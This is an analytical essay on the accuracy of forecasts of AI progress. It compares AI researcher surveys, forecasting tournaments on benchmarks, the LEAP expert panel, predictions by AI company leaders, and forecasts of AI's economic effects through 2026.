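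Forecasts for physical tasks, by contrast, have tended to be too early. The date forecast for AI to do laundry had passed by 2023 without AI managing it, and respondents in 2022 had pushed back the dates for laundry, Lego and running by between one and six years. In 2023, respondents expected that AI would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, five years before it could prove publishable theorems. When asked which existing occupation would be among the last to be automated, they most often named one in computing or mathematics. Perhaps people see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's.

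### The forecast for a Millennium Prize problem

AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. There are seven of these, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one. The survey defined a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that this task would be feasible within 27 years, by about 2050, and they expected no other task on the list to take longer. According to Todd, the median in December 2024 was about 2054.

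In September 2026, 21 months after that survey, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Respondents had expected this to take about 30 years.

A forecast that gives an outcome a 50% chance by 2054 still leaves some chance that it happens as early as 2026. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance over 30 years would imply a chance of about 4% in the first 21 months, so this miss on its own could be bad luck. But the forecast for publishable theorems was also too late, and so were all nine of the 2022 forecasts that Alexander could score. The two mathematical misses share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than two independent misses would be.

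The 2024 forecast also conflicted with the HLMI date from the same survey. Respondents expected HLMI in 2042 but AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem only in 2054, even though machines that do every task better than people must be able to solve such a problem. In 2023, the two dates had been only three years apart. Between the surveys, the HLMI date moved five years earlier and the Millennium Prize date four years later, just after OpenAI's first reasoning model had sharply raised scores on competition mathematics. Different people may have answered the two questions, but this pattern would be unlikely if the field had a considered view of the matter.

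Respondents could have missed because they misjudged how fast AI was improving or how far it still had to go, and the second mistake need not involve compounding. Todd made the second mistake when he gave only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, partly because he thought the step from hard problems with known answers to new insights might be larger than it was. The survey had no question about expected growth rates, so it can't show which mistake most respondents made.

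Mathematicians were surprised too. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), an informal survey that began among graduate students at MIT, opens with the remark that AI's ability to prove theorems had improved faster than most of them were prepared for. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that a smaller expert panel in 2025 gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040.

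### Who did not answer

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not take part, so even a small difference between their views and the respondents' would matter. For example, if respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 and everyone else would have given it 40%, the average for everyone invited would be 41%. One reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, thought that researchers who weren't worried about AI had probably ignored the 2023 survey and would have answered differently.

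AI Impacts took more precautions against nonresponse bias than most pollsters do. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. A comparable survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. Most of Grace's checks concern the answers about human extinction rather than the dates, but one suggests a small bias towards later dates. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents.

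AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the companies that build the most advanced models have been publishing less at the six venues. Their staff, who see new models before anyone else, are therefore probably underrepresented. On the other hand, Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the forecast dates too early. The size of either effect is unknown.

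Respondents also have little reason to work out an answer. AI Impacts paid some 2,000 participants about $50 each, regardless of whether their forecasts turned out to be right. The survey takes about 15 minutes, which is too short to look up past rates of progress, extrapolate them and check the result. It still records what researchers expected in a given year, and the change from 2061 to 2042 is good evidence that their expectations shifted. Grace herself treats the forecasts as rough estimates, and thinks they are better used as a reason to study a question closely than as numbers to act on.

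## Forecasting tournaments on AI benchmarks

Forecasting tournaments avoid some weaknesses of the AI Impacts surveys. Their questions cover events that happen soon enough to check, many reward accuracy, and participants usually have time to look things up. Since 2021, people have predicted AI's benchmark scores in three contests. In the first two, most forecasters expected far too little progress, including superforecasters, who had top records in past tournaments that were mostly about geopolitics and economics. In the third, most of the median forecasts were close to the actual scores.

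### The three contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, started the first contest in August 2021. He describes it in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022). Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The contest ran on Hypermind, which pays people for accurate probabilities, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

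The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or catastrophic risk in general. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views of the risks.

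The third contest was a survey run by the website AI Digest and described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted how far AI would get by the end of 2025, and a public leaderboard later ranked them.

For the XPT, the table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual result. The other rows show a single predicted value.

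| Contest | Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | Paid forecasters | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Paid forecasters | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters; experts | MATH, 2024 | 9.3% chance; 21.4% chance | Higher than expected |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters; experts | MMLU, 2024 | 7.2% chance; 25% chance | Higher than expected |
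| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters; experts | QuALITY (reading long texts), 2024 | 20.1% chance; 43.5% chance | Higher than expected |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters; experts | Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% chance; 8.6% chance | July 2025 |
| AI Digest, 2024–25 | Volunteers | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest, 2024–25 | Volunteers | RE-Bench (machine-learning research), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
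| AI Digest, 2024–25 | Volunteers | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest, 2024–25 | Volunteers | OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest, 2024–25 | Volunteers | Cybench (hacking competitions), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest, 2024–25 | Volunteers | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

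A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a reference solution by a human engineer, and scores can go higher.

### The 2021 forecasts

When Steinhardt's contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the following June and, according to Planned Obsolescence, thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20%. The actual score was 50.3%, roughly what they had predicted for 2025, a forecast Steinhardt had found surprisingly high.

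The MATH score rose almost four times as far as the forecasters had predicted, measured in log-odds, and the MMLU score almost twice as far. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Their forecasts for the other two benchmarks were closer, slightly too low for recognising actions in videos and slightly too high for recognising images altered to fool the system.

The forecasters were partly unlucky on MATH, because Google released Minerva's score on the day of the deadline. Had the deadline been a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. But a good forecast should give some probability to a sudden jump, and these forecasts gave it almost none.

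Hypermind's software contributed to the misses by limiting how wide some forecasts could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have captured the MMLU result. He thought his MATH forecast would very probably have missed anyway. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI. Its members could choose any distribution, but they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% in 2026. An AI model scored above 50% in 2022.

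### Later rounds

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June, which he later reviewed in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). He was slightly too high on MATH, where the actual score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and slightly too low on MMLU, where the score fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did about as well.

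Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt but did worse. The MMLU score was again far outside their predicted range. At one point their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would give about 74%.

Steinhardt ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. He based the ranking on only two benchmarks. The XPT had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he had to judge its participants by how far their forecasts fell below newer ones from Metaculus.

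Even the better forecasters guessed too low when they looked further ahead. The median forecasts for MATH in 2024 were 80.7% from Steinhardt and 80% from the XPT's AI experts. The best score at the end of 2024 was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). In log-odds, the score had risen about twice as much since June 2022 as Steinhardt had expected.

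Steinhardt thinks that most machine-learning researchers would have been even further off than Hypermind in 2021, but hardly any of them wrote down a forecast, so this is hard to check. One person told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt suggests two reasons why the experts of 2022 did better. Those who choose to register a forecast may be better informed than their colleagues, and people think harder about a formal prediction with money attached than about a casual remark.

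### Equal scores, unequal on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the four AI results in the table an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

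The four AI questions were only about a tenth of the total, and both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot of progress in the technology they study, which would explain why the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

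Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was not enough to beat the trend rule.

### Forecasts of spending on training

XPT forecasters also predicted how much the most expensive AI experiment would cost in 2024, 2030 and 2050. In an analysis written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar converted their answers into yearly growth rates and compared them with Epoch AI's.

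| Source | Growth in spending per year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% | 7 to 11 years |
| XPT experts | 5.7% to 19.5% | 4 to 13 years |
| Epoch AI | 34% to 91.4% | 1.1 to 2.4 years |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's is an 80% interval that draws on research published after the tournament, while the XPT's are based on the median participant's 5th and 95th percentiles for 2024 and 2050. The gap is still very large. At 11% a year, spending almost doubles in six years, while at 34% it grows almost sixfold. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Epoch AI's model of when AI will transform the economy, the median date moved from 2036 to 2065. The slower spending growth they forecast contributed most to the shift, closely followed by the slower algorithmic progress they forecast.

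The median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million among the XPT's superforecasters and $60 million among its experts. GPT-4, released less than five months after the tournament ended, had cost about $63 million, according to a leak cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. For 2030, both groups expected only about $100 million to $180 million.

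These figures suggest trend damping. Growth from $35 million to $100 million in six years is about 19% a year. If superforecasters expected at least that rate until 2030 but only 6% to 11% a year on average until 2050, they must have expected a sharp slowdown after 2030.

Participants gave several reasons for expecting slow growth. Some thought the cost of the largest training runs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. One team repeated Carey's calculation that continuing the old trend would soon require $200 billion. Others mentioned the limited supply of text, budget cuts at technology companies and the falling price of computing. One suggestion was that researchers had been showing off and that companies would soon become more sensible.

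Carey's calculation was correct, but it showed only that spending couldn't keep growing at the old rate. Growth could slow a great deal and still be much faster than 11% a year. The participants seem to have concluded that growth would nearly stop, without considering the rates in between.

Discussion led the experts to lower their forecasts. A reader of Planned Obsolescence who looked up the full results found that the experts had started with much higher figures for 2030, while superforecasters raised theirs only a little.

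### Why superforecasters expected too little

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the XPT, found that many of the other superforecasters saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. In the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he also says that he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that participants had too many questions to discuss any of them properly. He saw only part of the tournament, but other evidence also suggests that superforecasters were not following AI closely. In the first stage, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%. Minerva had reached 50% at about the time those forecasts were due, and Steinhardt says the superforecasters' figure was low because they had missed that result.

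Superforecasters' usual methods may also work poorly for forecasting AI. Many geopolitical questions are about whether something unusual, such as a coup, will happen by a certain date. A good start is to look up how often such events happen and assume the status quo will probably last. If 5% of governments like the one in question fall each year, always answering 5% gives an average Brier score of about 0.05 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

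Forecasting no change fails when a quantity keeps growing. If the quantity doubles every six months, the forecast is too low by a factor of four after one year and sixteen after two. The XPT had few questions about quantities like this. The Forecasting Research Institute says that the two simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Superforecasters could therefore do well overall while being badly wrong about AI.

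Base rates can be useful for AI too, but the forecast depends on which past cases the forecaster chooses. Someone who looks at 75 years of promises about AI will expect disappointment, but scores on new benchmarks sometimes rise quickly. A reader of Steinhardt's first report cited Lambada, a language test on which the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader admitted thinking of this example in hindsight, but it would have been a good reason in 2021 to forecast a much wider range of scores on MATH.

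Neglect of exponential growth does not explain the MATH miss very well. When the benchmark came out, its creators found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, so a careful extrapolation of that trend would also have been far too low. Hypermind's forecasters expected more progress on MATH in 2021 than Steinhardt did, which suggests that general forecasting skill was of some use. The superforecasters' low forecasts for spending are better evidence of difficulty forecasting growth, because data on past spending were available to them and many looked at the data.

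### Why the 2025 forecasts were closer

Respondents to the AI Digest survey made nearly exact forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench. Their forecasts were about 13 points too low on OSWorld, 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. The errors on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified are about the same size in log-odds. OSWorld's creators changed most of its tasks during 2025, which makes its scores hard to compare over time.

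The survey caused part of the miss on Cybench. It listed 35% as the best score so far, and Binksmith and colleagues learned only later that OpenAI's o1 had already scored 45%. If respondents had expected the same rise in log-odds from 45%, their median would have been about 71%, almost halving the error. Epoch AI, which reviewed the results, found that many respondents had also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

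A misleading starting point may have had the opposite effect on forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents reasoned from a score of 72% for o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. But o3 had five attempts at each problem, and the survey counted only single-attempt scores.

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which makes the FrontierMath forecast look more accurate than it was. The best score had been 2%, and OpenAI reported about 24% for o3. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. o3 passed the earlier group's median before 2025 began. The overall median came within a point of the right answer because the two groups' errors offset each other. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, twice as many of the ranked forecasters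 answered after the announcement as before it.

The short horizon also helped, because errors in the estimated rate of progress had less time to build up. Respondents forecast about a year ahead, while the XPT's questions about 2024 required forecasts more than two years ahead. But a short horizon doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Hypermind's forecasters were wrong about MATH with less than a year to go.

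Respondents were also an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, and 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. They probably followed AI more closely than most superforecasters did in 2022, and they could learn from earlier forecasting errors. During the XPT, one participant had already cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

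The survey gives little evidence that forecasters did well just by being optimistic in a good year for AI. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later. Staff of the AI Futures Project, which is known for expecting rapid progress, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and they did worst on questions where their predictions were too high.

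Even this group badly underestimated revenue, which has no ceiling to limit the error. The survey gave an outdated figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' combined annualized revenue, which Epoch AI now puts at about $6.4 billion for the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct figure. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion. Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of these ranges did for revenue, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

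Respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. The median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

### Few independent outcomes

The XPT's AI results favour the experts over the superforecasters, but how strongly depends on how independent the four results were. If they were fully independent, multiplying the chances that each group gave them makes all four together about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If they amount to a single surprise counted four times, the ratio is only between two and four, depending on which result one uses. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so the true strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these extremes.

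The contests also took place during a few years of very rapid progress, so someone who predicted fast progress on everything would have done well on most of the AI questions without understanding any of them. The XPT's climate questions would have exposed this habit, but Steinhardt's contest and the AI Digest survey had few questions that could.

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The scores so far do little to show which group's long-range views are more accurate, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100.

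## Expert panels, company leaders and the public compared

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, now also surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month to see how their views change as results come in. All three groups have underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks with results so far. Leaders of AI companies have more often promised things that came late or that nobody can check. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on the economy by now, and they appear to have been about right.

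### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Tetlock and Karger describe a panel of 339 experts, made up of highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and AI policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population, but many of these participants were unusually engaged in earlier studies, so they may think harder about their forecasts than most people would.

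The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as the AI Impacts survey takes. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and 47% of superforecasters' explanations are over 100 words long, compared with 25% of experts'. For many quantities, panelists give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median.

Experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. For 2030, the median expert predicted that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath and assist with 18% of US working hours, while the median member of the public predicted 50% and 10%. Members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies expected about as much progress as the rest, so inattention doesn't seem to explain the public's lower figures. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Forecasts differed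 little between types of expert, such as computer scientists and economists.

The experts disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them thought drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter thought the share would be below 10%.

Some of the medians imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected AI's share of US electricity use to rise from about 1% to 7% by 2030 and 12% by 2040. At those rates, the share would double about every two years until 2030, then take almost 13 years to double again. Some flattening is reasonable because a share of electricity can't grow forever, but 12% is far from any physical limit. The XPT's superforecasters had expected a similar slowdown in spending on training.

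The institute initially misreported one LEAP result. It had described three levels of AI progress, and it reported that experts gave a 23% chance to the fastest, "rapid" one by 2030. But the question had asked how panelists would describe progress in 2030, not how fast it would be. A forecaster who is almost certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The pseudonymous writer titotal explained the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its wording in the report and in *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It had asked about panelists' opinions so that it could score the answers, since no official statistic will show whether AI progress was rapid.

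### The first outcomes

The forecasts in this table come from LEAP, and most of the outcomes from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2030 | Experts 75%; public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
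| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The experts' largest error was on FrontierMath. Only 23% of them had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI passed that level about four years before then.

The experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro proved too low even sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the results. According to Todd, the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%.

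These percentages are imprecise. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while each of the best earlier models had solved one. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. With only 15 problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate between about 12% and 62%. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but the set is too small to show by how much.

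The forecast for AI-assisted work was too low partly because the survey gave panelists a starting figure that was too low. That figure put the recent share of working hours assisted by AI at 2%, so an answer of 4% meant they expected the share to double. The researchers who produced that estimate later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Growth from 4.1% to 5.7% is only about 40%. If the revised figure is right, panelists overestimated how fast the use of AI at work was growing, even though their forecast was too low.

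Todd concludes from such results and from public statements that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. In his view, AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that people would have forecast well if they had expected what leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

This ranking is plausible, but only some of the forecasts behind it are directly comparable. The three LEAP groups answered the same questions, and experts and superforecasters differed from each other by much less than either group missed the outcomes. Company leaders chose what to predict and how vaguely to word it. Their errors can also be larger than the delays suggest. If an ability doubles every four months, a leader whose six-month forecast takes 18 months to come true overestimated that ability eightfold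 at the original deadline.

The ranking may not hold for every subject either. In a later wave, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters, as de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. That doesn't settle when AI will beat superforecasters, but their date looks the most realistic of the three. Perhaps they expected more progress here because the question was about their own skill.

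### How the panel changed its mind

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had asked nine months earlier. Panelists placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average answers of panelists who took part both times.

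| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, closing half the gap between the two groups, while the public's forecasts hardly changed. These changes were small given that AI reached several milestones years earlier than the panel had forecast. They could still be reasonable, because someone can accept that AI solves harder problems than expected and still doubt that society will change much by 2040.

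The same wave included a question about when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The question defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected agreement by 2050. Tetlock and Karger report that leaders of AI companies had been predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

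### One forecaster's errors

Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most panelists', but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

One was averaging two trends. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often chose a figure about halfway between the two trends. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar compromise in early 2026. The best measured 50% time horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and the author raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. A month later, the author thought 24 hours was too low.

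A forecast that compromises between two growth trends tends to miss whichever one holds. Starting from five hours, a horizon that doubles every seven months reaches about 16 hours after a year, and one that doubles every four months reaches 40. A forecast of 26 hours is too high by a factor of about 1.6 if the slower trend holds and too low by about the same factor if the faster one does. Averaging is still sensible for someone who can't tell which trend will hold, as long as the forecast's range includes both outcomes. But a forecaster who averages on every question will be too low on all of them if AI stays on the faster trend.

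Todd's other habit was reading percentage scores linearly instead of in log-odds. FrontierMath scores show when this matters and how much. The best score was 2% in November 2024, OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 a month later, and the score was 40% at the end of 2025. Suppose a forecaster had then assumed that 2026 would bring the same improvement as 2025.

| Starting score for 2025 | Same rise in percentage points | Same rise in log-odds |
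|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 78% | 96% |
| 25% (after o3) | 55% | 57% |

The actual score had reached 94% by September 2026. Using log-odds helps a lot when the starting score is close to zero but hardly at all when it is 25%. The starting point matters more than the scale, and choosing it here means deciding whether o3 was part of the trend or a lucky jump.

Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. He forecast that the 80% time horizon would be six hours at the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October. His forecast that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Of the five LEAP forecasts he counts, three were within his stated range and two were much too low.

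Other evidence suggests that people who forecast AI are overconfident as well as inclined to underestimate progress. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning security researcher, collected 90% intervals for future AI developments from readers of his website and found that the intervals were too narrow, with too many outcomes both above and below them. Wider intervals would have reduced both kinds of miss, whereas raising every forecast would have fixed some misses and created others.

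### What company leaders predicted

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within 12 months. The six-month deadline passed in September. In October, Amodei said that the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with.

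Whether Amodei was right depends on whose code counts and how one measures it. He hadn't limited the prediction to Anthropic, and most listeners probably took it to cover programmers in general, for whom it had not come true by the deadline. AI's share also depends on whether deleted lines count. If a programmer has AI write 900 lines, deletes 600 of them and writes another 100 by hand, AI wrote 90% of all the lines but only 75% of those that remain.

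Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Because he wrote only that this might happen, no outcome could strictly prove the forecast wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI both released coding agents in 2025 that many programmers used at work, so a lenient judge could count the first half as correct. Altman didn't say how to measure company output or how large a change would be material, so the second half is harder to judge.

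Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. A month later, he said that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI smarter than the smartest human, would probably arrive "next year, within two years". In January 2026, he moved the date back, saying that such AI might arrive by the end of that year, and no later than 2027.

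Musk set a clear deadline, but it was unclear what he meant by "smarter". By autumn 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve, so on one reading his forecast came true about a year late. Nobody had shown that it had come true under LEAP's definition, which covers every mostly non-physical occupation.

People can also turn a vague remark into a forecast when they repeat it. Tetlock and Karger cite Amodei as an example of leaders who predict that AI will greatly speed up economic growth by the 2030s. But in the passage they quote, Amodei calls 20% annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario", which is a hope rather than a prediction.

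Turning a remark into a precise forecasting question can change its meaning. Altman has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars are coming "pretty soon". LEAP asked when three companies with at most five full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2032. That doesn't contradict Altman, because the question set a higher bar, with ten times the value and half the staff.

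Company leaders see unreleased models, which should help them forecast the next few months. They also need to attract investors, customers and staff, and promising rapid progress helps with all three. A wrong forecast does them little harm, since few people check it. These incentives are a reason to discount leaders' confident claims, but they don't show which claims are wrong.

### Keeping score fairly

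The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 predictions by prominent forecasters. By September 2026, it had settled five and judged only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four it marked as missed were Amodei's forecast about code, Altman's about agents, Musk's for 2025 and Hinton's about radiologists.

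The score of one in five is weak evidence of forecasters' general accuracy, because the Ledger selects what it calls the loudest predictions, and these are likely to be bolder than most. Even if it had picked five predictions at random, one success would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Grading each claim as right or wrong also treats a forecast that comes true three months late the same as one that never comes true.

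People who think AI is underestimated can choose examples just as selectively. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but so many people make predictions about AI that someone will be right about almost any outcome. To judge Schmidt's skill, we would need a list of his other predictions.

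The *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, publishes such a list. Each edition makes predictions for the next 12 months and grades those from the year before. By its own count, 33 of 69 came true, or 48%. Publishing every prediction before the outcome is known prevents failures from being quietly dropped. However, the report grades its own predictions, and without stated probabilities a hit rate is weak evidence of skill. Someone can score 95% by predicting only near-certainties, while 48% would be excellent if each prediction had a one-in-five chance.

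### Forecasts of economic effects

Forecasts of AI's economic effects have so far been more accurate than forecasts of its capabilities. Todd writes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by autumn 2026, and that none had occurred.

For later years, the most detailed forecasts come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The median respondent in every group expected annual GDP growth of 2.5%. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run.

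The economists gave modest forecasts even though they did not expect AI to stall. On average, they gave a 47% chance of "moderate" progress by 2030, in which AI could do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, and a 14% chance of "rapid" progress, in which it would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper, they pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power.

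AI can progress quickly while the economy grows slowly. AI assisted with about 5.7% of work at the end of 2025. If it made that work 20% more productive, total productivity would rise by about 1.1%. Because that gain would have built up over several years, it would be hard to see among the usual ups and downs in economic statistics.

Some workers may already feel larger effects. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was unrelated to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

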